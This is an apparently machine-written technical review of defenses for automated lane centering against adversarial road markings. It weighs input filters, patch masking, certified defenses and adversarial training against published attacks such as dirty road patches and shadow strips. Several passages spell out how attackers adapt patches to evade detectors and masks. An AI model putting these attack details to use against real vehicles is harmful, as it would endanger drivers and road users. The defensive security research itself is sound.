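# Defenses for lane perception against adversarial road markings

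## How camera-based lane centering works and how road markings mislead it

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Tesla, General Motors, Honda, Toyota, Volvo and other carmakers sell cars with it. Most of these systems find the lane with a forward-facing camera and a lane detection network, a neural network that turns camera images into the positions or curves of the lane lines. Since 2019, security researchers have shown several times that a pattern on the road can make such a network detect a lane that is not there, and that the car may then follow it. An adversarial road marking is a patch, sticker, painted line or light pattern made to cause this error. Engineers have proposed defenses at almost every point between the camera and the steering wheel.

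### From camera frame to steering command

OpenPilot is the driver-assistance system researchers know best, because its code is public. Owners add it to an ordinary car by mounting a device much like a dashcam. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked at about version 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

The camera delivers 20 frames a second. Software crops each frame to an image of the road ahead, 512 pixels wide and 256 high. The lane detection network takes this image together with 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame, which steady the output because lane lines hardly change shape in a twentieth of a second. The network outputs the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each consists of 192 points, one for every metre ahead of the car, with an uncertainty for each point and a confidence score for the whole line.

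Next comes curve fitting. For each line OpenPilot looks for the cubic polynomial

y(d) = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d² + c₃d³

that lies closest to the points, where d is the distance ahead and y the sideways position. The desired path is a weighted average of the fitted lines, and lines with higher confidence get more weight. Two quantities that many defenses check follow directly from the curve midway between the lane lines. The lateral offset, meaning the car's sideways distance from the lane center, is the size of c₀. The curvature, meaning how sharply a path bends, equals one divided by the bend's radius, and close to the car it is roughly 2c₂ as long as the car points along the lane. A bend with a radius of 500 m has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. Since every point enters the fit, a marking that displaces points 20 m ahead also shifts the curve directly in front of the bumper.

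Every 50 milliseconds, a controller uses the desired path, the speed and the current steering angle to calculate which steering angle would best follow the path within the car's physical limits. The last step sends steering commands 100 times a second and limits how far each can turn the steering. One false frame therefore moves the car by less than a millimetre, so an attack has to work over many frames. Some networks output a path or a desired curvature instead of lane lines, and that output then becomes the attacker's target, as *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes.

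The chain is also a loop, so if a marking shifts the reported lane to the right, the car steers right and the next frame shows the road from further right. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, in which the car's steering changes what its camera records next. Running a network over a fixed set of photographs leaves it out, and the results can differ greatly. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared four major types of lane detection and found that the customary accuracy scores fail to reflect how robust a network is in end-to-end driving. Testing part of the system alone can also make an attack look worse than it is. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection in one component but did not affect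 the complete driving system, with its tracking, planning and control. A better score on still images is therefore not enough to show that a defense keeps a car in its lane.

### Kinds of adversarial road marking

Attacks on lane detection mostly use either objects that somebody places on the road or patterns of light and shadow that fall on it, according to the short survey in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025). (The survey also lists attacks on the training data, after which an ordinary traffic cone can set off the error. Those involve no marking on the road and call for different defenses.)

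The first attacks used stickers. Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that a few stickers on the road had led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The security company Sophos quoted the lab as explaining that the driving decision relied on camera lane recognition alone. Jing, Tang and colleagues, some of them from the same lab, repeated the attack more systematically in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), using a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. At a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop, the network detected a lane line where there were only small stickers, and the car swerved 5.1 m into the oncoming lane at about 40 km/h. Jing and colleagues blame over-sensitivity, because the network detected a strong line from a mark that a driver would hardly notice. The swerve is on video, but their reported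 time of 0.918 seconds is hard to believe, because moving 5.1 m sideways that fast takes an acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than the tyres of an ordinary car can supply.

False lines are much less effective where real lane lines are present. Sato and colleagues digitally drew solid white lines across lanes that already had markings, and kept the most harmful line they could find for each scene. These lines worked in 2.5% of scenes over the shortest stretch of road they tried and in 54% over the longest. Their own method, the dirty road patch attack, hides an optimized pattern in what looks like a dirty repair patch, and it worked in 66% and 100% of scenes over the same stretches. The real lane lines stay visible and a human sees stained asphalt, but the lane that the network detects bends to one side. A defense that checks for suspicious extra lines may catch stickers, but a dirty road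 patch adds no line that a person would recognize as one.

Attackers can project false lane lines onto a road without leaving a physical mark. In an abstract circulated by the cryptology association IACR (2020), Nassi and colleagues reported that projected images could make a Tesla Model X steer into the lane of oncoming traffic. The trade site Security Affairs published their account of the car following phantom lanes across the yellow line. Jing and colleagues object that such projections work only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice them.

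Sunlight removes the first of those restrictions. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes the Negative Shadow attack, in which an object beside the road casts a shadow with bright strips in it, and the network detects the strips as lane lines. In simulation, only a complete false lane caused a dangerous maneuver. With a single false line, OpenPilot fell back on the real marking or the curb. In a road test in a controlled area, a 2022 Honda Civic with a Comma 3X, the device that runs OpenPilot, left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The lane lines were 1.6 m apart, which is narrower than the car, so the test confirms that the car will follow strips of sunlight but gives little idea of how far it would stray on a road of normal width.

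In the same work, people watched simulated drives and were asked to flag anything abnormal, and 83.6% missed the pattern. In clear weather, 20% flagged the attack, compared with 14% who raised an alert in control videos with no attack. The drives were at around 10 km/h or less, so viewers had far more time to look than a driver has at normal speed.

The Tesla demonstrations date from 2019 to 2021 and used hardware and software from that time or earlier. The sunlight test used an add-on device in place of Honda's own system. One cannot infer from these tests how a carmaker's current system would react.

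### How far and how fast

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response alongside its findings on the sticker attack. Tesla said the attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. That makes the driver the main defense, and researchers can measure whether a driver can act in time.

Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful if, within 2.5 seconds, it causes a lateral deviation of 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road. Lateral deviation is how far an attack moves the car sideways from where it would otherwise have driven. The distances are (L − C)/2, where L is the lane's width and C is the car's. A Toyota RAV4 is 2.13 m wide with its mirrors, which leaves 0.735 m on each side in a 3.6 m highway lane and 0.285 m in a 2.7 m local one. A successful attack is therefore enough to move a centered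 car to the lane line, but not necessarily to cause a crash. A car that was already off center may reach the line sooner or later.

Sato and colleagues take their 2.5-second driver reaction time from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to act on it. British guidance uses 3 seconds. These values all describe braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that taking back the wheel from an automated system is comparable, since the driver's hands are idle, as the braking foot normally is. They consider the limit generous to the driver, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot had stopped working. Jing and colleagues, however, cite reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events. The choice of reaction time matters less than one might expect,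 because the average attack takes less time than any of these.

The main experiment used 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip was attacked once to the left and once to the right, giving 80 scenarios. A simple model of the car's motion computed where the attacked car would go, and software shifted and rotated the recorded frames to match, making this a closed-loop simulation. The experiment tested three levels of visibility for the stains on the patch. With the faintest stains, the attack succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%) and took 0.903 seconds on average. With stronger stains, it succeeded in all 80 and took slightly less time. The success rate stayed at 95% or more when the car's actual track differed by up to a metre on average from the one the attacker had planned for, so ordinary variation in driving offers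 little protection.

These numbers are the 2021 baseline for judging the defenses. How well they carry over to a real road is less certain, because Sato and colleagues tested the stages of the attack separately and never drove a car over a full-size patch. They printed a patch at one-twelfth scale and put it in front of the real OpenPilot camera, which produced a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, where they had predicted 23.4°. In a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h, they replaced the output of the lane detection network with the output recorded under attack, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs.

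The Camry runs also show how the car's existing safety features responded. Lane departure warning gave no alert because it uses lane lines from the same network. Automatic emergency braking never triggered. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. To test whether drivers would notice the patch in time, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of driver's-view images and asked whether they would take over. Even with the most visible stains, fewer than a quarter would have done so before the attack took effect.

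### What counts as detecting an attack

Many defenses raise an alarm when something about the lane looks wrong. Their detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and their false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger one. A case may be a frame, a lane line or a whole drive, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which.

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, at 20 frames a second, raises one false alarm every five seconds if errors are independent, or 720 in an hour of driving. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.0014% per frame. A designer can require several alarming frames in a row, but this removes far fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, requiring three in a row would turn 1% into one in a million, or roughly one false alarm in 14 hours. Errors in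 neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because a tar seam that looks like a lane line stays in view for a second or two and can set off the detector in every frame.

For the same reason, a detector that misses the patch in one frame will probably miss it in the next. An attack that succeeds in 0.9 seconds gives the detector about 18 frames, but these amount to far fewer than 18 independent chances to catch it. The car also needs some of that time to steer back.

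A detector's performance depends on what the attacker knows. Sato and colleagues assume full knowledge of the lane-centering system, which an attacker can get by buying or renting the same model and reverse-engineering it. Even without an exact match, patches made for one version of OpenPilot's network worked on other versions 63% of the time. An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the attack to pass it. Suppose a defense raises an alarm when the camera and a map disagree by more than half a metre about the car's position in the lane. It may catch every patch that pushes the car sideways as hard as possible, but an adaptive attacker would design a patch that keeps the disagreement at 0.4 m, and on a local road 0.285 m is enough for the attack to succeed. A detection rate measured only on attacks that predate the defense is therefore an upper estimate of the rate against adaptive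 attacks.

An alarm does not keep the car in its lane, so the software also has to respond to it. Handing control to a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over is too slow against an attack that needs 0.9 seconds. The software can instead hold the path it had before the alarm, slow down, or take the lane's position from another source, but each option has its own risk when the alarm is false. Holding the old path, for example, is harmless on a straight road but dangerous at the start of a bend. An adaptive attacker may even try to trigger the alarm by placing a marking where sudden braking or an abrupt handover would cause harm.

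## Removing or detecting adversarial patches in the camera image

Software can stop an adversarial road marking as early as the camera image, by removing or detecting the patch before the image reaches the lane detection network. This kind of defense is fairly easy to add to an existing system because it leaves the network and the steering control unchanged. How well it works depends largely on how different the patch looks from the asphalt and lane paint that the network needs to detect lanes.

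### Filters that need no retraining

Sato and colleagues put five standard filters in front of OpenPilot's network, one at a time, and reran the dirty road patch attack on their 80 scenarios:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail. They tried six quality settings, from 50 down to 1.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to a coarser scale, here from 8 bits to between 7 and 2.
- Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel.
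- Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of a square window around it, 5 to 20 pixels wide.
- An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. They trained four versions on ordinary driving footage, so that the rebuilt image would ideally lack patterns that ordinary roads do not have.

For each setting, they recorded how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane with the filter on and no attack. Every filter could lower the attack's success rate if made strong enough, but the car then began to leave its lane without any attack. At the settings that left normal driving fully intact, the attack succeeded in 99 to 100% of the 80 scenarios, so each filter prevented it in at most one. Judging by the description, the patches do not appear to have been optimized against the filters, so an adaptive attacker should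 do at least as well.

Researchers developed filters such as brightness rounding against a different kind of attack, which changes pixels all over the image by amounts too small to see. Rounding works well there. Reducing each pixel from eight bits to five leaves 32 of the 256 brightness levels, spaced 8 apart, so a disturbance of two or three levels mostly disappears. But rounding shifts the brightness of a stain 50 levels lighter than the asphalt by at most about 4 levels, so the stain stays visible. Rounding coarse enough to erase it would also make worn lane paint merge with the road.

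Blurring can also erase the lane lines. If the camera's focal length is 900 pixels, a lane line 10 cm wide appears 4.5 pixels wide at 20 m. A median filter erases any stripe narrower than about half its window, so a 10-pixel window removes the line beyond 18 m and a 20-pixel window beyond 9 m.

The patch also has to work after being printed and filmed from a changing perspective, before any filter is applied. In the miniature test, Sato and colleagues varied the light from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly from dusk to an overcast midday, and the same printed patch still produced a steering angle of 20 to 24° to the left. A pattern that survives all this is unlikely to depend on detail that mild compression removes. The autoencoder probably fails for another reason. Stained and repaired asphalt is common in ordinary driving footage, so a network trained on such footage learns to reproduce it.

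Sato and colleagues kept the stains darker than the lane lines, so a brightness threshold could in principle separate the two. But the brightness of real paint varies with wear, shadow and glare. An attacker who knew about the threshold could also use brighter stains, since the limit on brightness only keeps the patch inconspicuous.

### Smoothing the sharpest parts of the image

A more selective filter changes only the suspicious parts of the image. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) starts from the observation that adversarial patches concentrate a lot of abrupt brightness change in a small area. The method has four steps:

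1. Compute the gradient at each pixel, which measures how steeply brightness changes between that pixel and its neighbours.
2. Mark the regions where the gradient is unusually high.
3. Smooth the marked regions and leave the rest alone.
4. Pass the image to the network.

The original experiments tested local gradient smoothing on image classifiers and included an adaptive attacker. Filters of this kind often block the calculation an attacker uses to improve a patch, so this attacker replaced the filter with a smooth approximation and optimized the patch through that. Local gradient smoothing resisted attack better than the other defenses in the comparison.

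A more recent test gave a less encouraging result. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack that leads a self-driving car along a route the attacker chooses. The attacker displays patches on a screen on the back of a vehicle about 12 m ahead, rather than on the road, and switches between them to make the victim steer left or right. The smoothing test ran closed-loop in a simulator and used an end-to-end driving agent, a network that plans a path from camera images without first detecting lane lines.

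On 14 routes with one intersection each, the smoothing filter reduced the victim's average compliance, the greatest distance it covered along the attacker's route divided by the route's length, only from 96.7% to 92.1%. Completed hijacks fell further, from 13 to 9, but in four of the five failures the victim covered 98 or 99% of the route before drifting off, and the fifth route had also failed without the filter. With so few routes, chance alone could produce a gap this size. Even after smoothing, the gradient inside the patch was 10.3 times that of its surroundings.

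Sun and colleagues attribute this resilience to having optimized the patches against the most unfavourable backgrounds they could find. A simpler explanation may be that the filter was too weak. They used a Gaussian blur with a width (sigma) of 0.2 and a kernel of 3 pixels. If the width is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel gets about four millionths of the central pixel's weight, and the blur leaves the image practically unchanged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stronger smoothing. It does show that the method is fast enough for driving, since it used 10.7 of the 50 milliseconds available for each frame.

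On a road, stronger smoothing that starts with the steepest gradients would tend to fade the real lane lines before the patch. This problem did not arise with a screen on the back of a car. White paint on dark asphalt produces some of the steepest gradients in the cropped road image, while stains darker than the paint produce weaker ones if their edges are equally sharp.

### Finding and masking the patch

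Other defenses try to locate the patch and delete it. *Segment and Complete* (2021), or SAC, trains a second network to mark which pixels belong to a patch. Because this network rarely marks every pixel correctly, a further step enlarges the marked area into a complete shape. This step provably covers the whole patch if the number of wrongly marked pixels stays below a limit, but the proof does not apply if the network misses the patch. SAC protected object detectors, networks that draw boxes around things such as people and cars, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. It also remained effective against adaptive attacks and patch shapes absent from its training.

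Later methods use other clues. According to *DiffPAD* (2024), some look for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are irregular and hard to predict. *DiffPAD* itself removes patches with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) detects a sudden inconsistency over time, then computes which pixels contributed most to it and covers them with neutral-colored blocks of 20 by 20 pixels. Small blocks can follow an irregular outline, and they hide little of the scene if the alarm is false. The methods also differ in speed. According to Sun and colleagues, diffusion-based cleaning takes about 200 milliseconds per frame, four times the time available.

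Almost all of this evidence comes from object detection and image classification, and there is reason to doubt that it carries over to lanes. A typical patch in that research is a conspicuous print on or near an object, whereas a dirty road patch looks like an ordinary repair. A network trained to find dirty road patches might flag every real repair, and a low false positive rate on everyday photographs would not rule that out. The sudden inconsistency may also be missing, because a patch lying on the road comes into view gradually and grows as the car approaches.

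Object detection scores do not transfer easily to lane perception either. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual accuracy score drops when a detector draws several overlapping boxes around a pedestrian, or one box that is too small, although a car would still brake in either case. A defense can therefore improve the score without preventing any dangerous error, and no such score can be converted into lateral deviation.

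Such defenses have also often failed once attackers took them into account. Hayes (2018) proposed one of the first defenses against visible patches, based on image restoration techniques, and broke it in the same paper with an attack described there as trivial. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) lists SentiNet, which finds suspicious regions from their influence on the network's output, as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, attribute such failures to assumptions about the attacker's tactics. Their defense moves the camera to view the scene from other positions, and they report that this cut attack success by 95% across several tasks. A car in its lane has little freedom to do that, and other viewpoints may not help much. From 45 camera positions, covering almost the full width of the lane and distances of 5 to 9 m, the miniature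 road patch always produced a steering angle of at least 23.4° to the left.

### Masking with a proof

A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the output, whatever the patch's pattern or position in the image, so the defense does not need to recognize the patch. Knowing the defense does not help an attacker whose patch stays within that size. This guarantee is called certified recovery. A weaker guarantee, certified detection, allows the patch to change the output but ensures an alarm if it does.

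Two earlier defenses were designed for image classifiers. PatchGuard (2021) uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, which the defense can then mask or outvote. This suits lane detection poorly, because where paint is worn or hidden, a network has to infer the line from distant parts of the road. PatchCleanser (2022) works with any classifier. It moves a mask across the image through a set of positions chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If the classifier gives every masked image the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, as *CrossCert* (2024) describes, it takes each masked image with a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. If one of these images keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label.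 If none does, it returns the majority label.

If the first mask hides the patch, a second mask should not change the image's label. If the label is wrong after the first mask, the patch is still visible, and one of the second masks will cover it and change the label. The proof applies to images that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that 62.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, met this condition for a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%.

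Many lane detection networks label every pixel, for instance as lane line or background, instead of giving the whole image one label as a classifier does. This is called semantic segmentation, and it makes masking harder because the hidden pixels need labels too. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a method named Demasked Smoothing. After masking the image, the method uses a separate network to fill the hidden area with a plausible reconstruction, then runs the segmentation. It repeats this for every mask and compares the results pixel by pixel.

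For certified detection, the masks are vertical columns at least as wide as the patch, and they overlap enough that one of them always hides it completely. The method outputs the ordinary segmentation and a map of verified pixels, where the labels from the original image and all the reconstructed images agree. If a patch changes the label of a pixel that was verified in the clean image, the pixel loses its verification. This is because the reconstruction from the mask that hides the patch is the same with or without the patch, so it still gives the pixel its original label, which no longer matches the new one.

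Certified recovery takes a vote. Each part of the image is visible in exactly one masked version and hidden in all the others. If a patch can touch at most T of K versions, the guarantee requires

K ≥ 2T + 1

and unanimity on the clean image. With columns as wide as the patch, T is 2, so five versions suffice: the patch can flip two votes, and three remain. The price is that each version shows only about a fifth of the scene, and the reconstruction has to invent the other four fifths.

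Yatsura and colleagues tested this on ADE20K, a photograph dataset with 150 classes of objects and surfaces. When detecting a patch that covered 1% of the image, they certified the correct label for 63.6% of pixels. The false positive rate was 20% of correctly labelled pixels in images without a patch. For recovery from a 0.5% patch, they certified 46.2% of pixels. Even without an attack, recovery reduced the segmentation's average overlap with the true regions from 53 to 25 on a scale from 0 to 100.

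The road surface would probably do better than these averages. For large classes such as road, building and sky, the guaranteed share of correctly labelled pixels averaged 57% under detection and 41% under recovery, compared with 33% and 13% over all classes. Lane lines would probably do worse because they are only a few pixels wide, and Yatsura and colleagues consider small objects difficult in principle, since a patch can cover them entirely.

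The defense was also far too slow for driving. Detection took about two hours for 2,000 images on five 2017-era graphics processors, or about 3.6 seconds per image, which is 72 times the 50 milliseconds available. Newer hardware reduces this time, but the method still has to reconstruct and segment every frame many times.

Later research has addressed parts of the problem, mostly for classifiers. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that masking now works better than voting for certified recovery of a single label, and that certified detection often forces a system to use its fallback. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images whose masked versions receive different labels, which earlier methods could not certify. *Certified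 Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) keeps PatchCleanser unchanged and trains the classifier on images with PatchCleanser's pairs of masks applied. A lane detection network could be trained in a similar way.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) made certification for segmentation fast enough to run in real time on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Their method limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes. This protects against small perturbations, but a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

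OpenPilot's network outputs positions of lane points instead of pixel labels, so the vote would have to be adapted and could use the median instead of the majority. If a patch can corrupt at most two of nine estimates, the median under attack still lies between the third and seventh smallest of the nine clean estimates. This guarantees only a range, which is useful only if the nine clean estimates are close together.

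### How large a road patch looks to the camera

All these guarantees need an upper limit on the patch's size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, explains that larger patches need larger masks. The size of a road patch in the image depends on its distance from the camera.

Sato and colleagues tested a patch 5.4 m wide and 70 m long in a simulator, and OpenPilot hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. The estimate below of the patch's share of the 512 by 256 pixel image assumes a flat, straight road, a camera 1.2 m above it, a focal length of 900 pixels and a horizon 50 rows below the top edge. A point d metres away then appears 1,080/d rows below the horizon, where the patch is 4,860/d pixels wide. Adding up the rows gives the following shares.

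| Distance to the near edge of the patch | Share of the image covered | Smallest rectangle that contains the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 20 m | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 10 m | 20% | 35% |
| 5.2 m (bottom edge of the image) | 58% | 75% |

Only the last column is comparable with the certified sizes, because Demasked Smoothing assumes a rectangular patch. At 50 m, the patch is just within the 1% limit for detection but exceeds the 0.5% limit for recovery. About one second later, a car traveling at a highway speed of 29 m/s is 20 m from the patch, and the rectangle is almost eight times the limit for detection. Yatsura and colleagues also tested larger patches and found that detection still performed well at 5% and that recovery deteriorated slowly up to 2%. At 20 m, the road patch exceeds those sizes too.

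A smaller patch does not cover much less of the image, because the near end of a patch takes up most of the area it covers. Sato and colleagues printed a miniature of a patch 4.8 m wide and 12 m long. At full size, it would cover 2.7% of the same camera's image at 20 m and 14% at 10 m.

The large patch's shape is also a problem, because at 20 m it is 243 pixels wide and a column that hides it takes up nearly half the image. Recovery needs five separate columns, which no longer fit in the image once the patch is closer than about 38 m. Horizontal bands would still fit, but Yatsura and colleagues certified only 32% of pixels with them.

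An attacker can also split the patch. Attacks using eight separate pieces succeeded in up to 93.8% of Sato and colleagues' scenarios. With N patches, the condition for recovery becomes K ≥ 2NT + 1, which for eight pieces and T = 2 means at least 33 masked versions, each showing about 3% of the road. The proofs also treat each image separately, but OpenPilot's network carries numbers over from the previous frame. Unless the defense keeps a separate history for every mask, those numbers can bring the patch's influence into a frame where a mask hides it.

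### When the mask hides the lane lines

Masking an adversarial patch on a traffic sign may still leave enough of the sign to read. A 5.4 m wide road patch is wider than a 3.6 m highway lane, so masking it also hides both lane lines. The dirty road patch leaves those lines visible, so masking it removes correct information that the network had during the attack.

The network receives the reconstructed image, so the method relies heavily on plausible filling. When Yatsura and colleagues filled the masked columns with plain black, the share of certified pixels in the detection test fell from 63% to 21%. When the patch is far away, a reconstruction can continue the lane lines from both ends of the gap, but as the car drives onto the patch, little real road remains in view to continue them from.

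The proofs do not cover this error, because they guarantee only that a patch does not change the answer. *MRCert* (2026) states that its theory, like earlier certification work, concerns robustness and not correctness. Suppose the reconstruction continues the lines straight ahead where the road enters a bend with a radius of 500 m. After d meters, the road has curved sideways by about d²/(2 × 500) meters, or 0.735 m at 27 m. At 29 m/s, a car that started in the center of a highway lane and followed the reconstructed lines would cross the real line in less than a second, about as fast as under the original attack.

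Masking only the stains would avoid much of this. The real lines would stay visible, and small blocks like those used in object detection could follow the outline of each stain. But the defense would then have to distinguish stains from paint, which would leave it without a proof of robustness. An adaptive attacker could place stains against the lines, or design a pattern that makes the patch finder mark the paint, so that the defense removes the lane lines from the image.

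## Adversarial training and robustness tests of lane detection networks

Hiding a road patch also hides lane lines that the network needs. Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image, so that the network detects the right lane even with the patch in view. During training, the network receives images that contain an attack, together with the correct lane lines. The defense adds no processing time while driving, because the network stays the same size.

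### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output f_θ(x) for an image x is from the correct answer y. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image, S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over all training images. For a dirty road patch, S would contain gray stains that stay inside the patch and are darker than lane paint. The choice of S matters because training includes no changes outside it.

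One training step for a lane detection network could go like this:

1. Take a road image with known lane lines and fill the area of a patch with random stains.
2. Run the network and calculate how far the stains bend the detected lane.
3. Calculate how the bend would change if each patch pixel became slightly brighter. Change every pixel a little in the direction that increases the bend, and bring any value outside the permitted range back to its limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
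4. Run the network on the finished image, compare the output with the true lane lines, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

Each repetition needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a training step with ten repetitions takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bond and Lingg (2022), working at General Motors, used a known shortcut in *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*. They started from random noise and changed it only once, which roughly doubles the computation of an ordinary step.

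The quantity that the attack maximizes in step 2 needs to be chosen carefully. If all the detected points of both lane lines are 0.3 m too far to the right, the fitted curves also shift by 0.3 m, which is enough to take a car over the line of a narrow local lane. If the errors instead alternate between 0.3 m left and 0.3 m right, the mean squared error is the same, but the curve fit averages them out and the car's path barely changes. An attack that maximizes the error of separate points or pixels does not distinguish between these cases, so it may produce errors that would never steer a car. In Bond and Lingg's tests, such an attack typically made the network label the entire image as one lane line. Software can easily reject that output, while a smoothly bent lane looks normal, so training against the first kind of error may not help against the second.

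Sato and Chen therefore gave their attacks a different target, the expected road center. It is the average sideways position of all detected lane lines, weighted by the network's confidence in each. For a network that outputs L cubic curves, it is

(1 / (L·|H|)) Σ_l Σ_{j ∈ H} (a_l j³ + b_l j² + c_l j + e_l)

where H is a set of image rows and a_l to e_l are the coefficients of line l. Maximizing this number pushes the lane to the right and minimizing it pushes the lane to the left. Alternating errors contribute almost nothing. The measure still gives every row equal weight, although the points close to the car matter more for steering.

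Training on separate images also doesn't account for how an attack's effect builds up over successive frames. A constant error in curvature moves the car sideways in proportion to the square of the distance travelled, so an error that lasts 20 frames moves it about 400 times as far as an error that lasts one. An error that adds little to the loss in any single image can therefore still take the car out of its lane.

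Patches optimized for one image are also weaker than those an attacker would use. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024) optimized patches for a single camera frame and tested them closed-loop in the driving simulator MetaDrive. When they pasted the patch at a fixed place in the camera image, the attack succeeded in 95 to 100% of drives, depending on the network. When they put it on the simulated road, where its size and perspective change as the car approaches, success fell to between 21 and 67% for three of the four networks. They attribute the lower rates to optimizing for a single frame. Sato and colleagues avoided this weakness by optimizing dirty road patches for the views the car has as it moves off course.

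### Four network designs under attack

Lane detection networks differ in how they represent a line, which limits the false lines they can output:

- A segmentation network labels every pixel, and software then fits curves to the lane-line pixels, which can form any shape. Jing and colleagues found this design in the Tesla Model S that they took apart.
- A row-wise classification network picks the most probable position of the line in each row of the image. This needs less computation, and one such network processes over 300 images a second.
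- An anchor-based network starts from a set of straight candidate lines and predicts how far the real line lies to the side of a candidate at each row.
- A polynomial network outputs the coefficients of a curve, so it can only report smooth lines.

Sato and Chen ran closed-loop tests of one network of each design on 20 recorded highway drives. OpenPilot's control software steered the simulated car along the middle of the detected lane. On each drive, they tried once to push the car left and once to push it right. They used patches of 5.4 by 36 m, which they optimized with full knowledge of the network. They also tested single false lines drawn on the road, improving these by trial and error using only the network's output. An attack succeeded if it moved the car more than 0.735 m to either side within 2.5 seconds.

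They then tested each network with the attacks made for the other three. In the table, "most effective" means the highest success rate among the attacks made for any of the four networks.

| Network and design | Off course without an attack | Patch made for this network | Most effective patch | Line made for this network | Most effective line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 30% | 98% | 98% | 70% | 83% |
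| UltraFast (row-wise) | 25% | 90% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 20% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| PolyLaneNet (polynomial) | 5% | 78% | 88% | 48% | 90% |

PolyLaneNet was by far the most robust network when each was tested against attacks made for it. When the car had to leave the lane on the side the attacker chose, these patches succeeded in 48% of scenarios with PolyLaneNet and in 75 to 78% with the others. But patches and lines made for LaneATT fooled PolyLaneNet more often than its own did, so the optimization had failed to find stronger attacks that existed. Sato and Chen correctly conclude that PolyLaneNet's robustness makes attacks harder to generate, but an attacker can avoid this difficulty by making the attack for another network, which removes nearly all of PolyLaneNet's advantage against drawn lines.

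PolyLaneNet's remaining advantage may partly reflect the roads. Most lane lines in the training data are straight, which biases PolyLaneNet toward straight lines, and highways are mostly straight. On a sharp bend, the same bias could take the car out of its lane. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT is weak against drawn lines because a straight false line may match one of its straight candidates. They add that LaneATT may have overfitted to its training images, which were brighter and had more contrast than those from the test drives.

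With one network per design, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the particular network. The MetaDrive results suggest that the particular network matters a lot. All four networks in those tests used segmentation, yet patches on the road succeeded in 21% of drives with ERFNet and 98% with ResNet-50. Another reason for caution is that three of Sato and Chen's four networks drove poorly even without an attack, straying more than 0.735 m from the human driver's track in at least a fifth of drives.

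### Accuracy scores and actual driving

Researchers usually judge lane detection by two scores from a 2017 competition held by the company TuSimple. Accuracy is the share of true lane points that the network locates to within 20 pixels. The F1 score combines the share of detected lines that are correct with the share of true lines that the network found. A line counts as correct if at least 85% of its points are within the 20-pixel limit.

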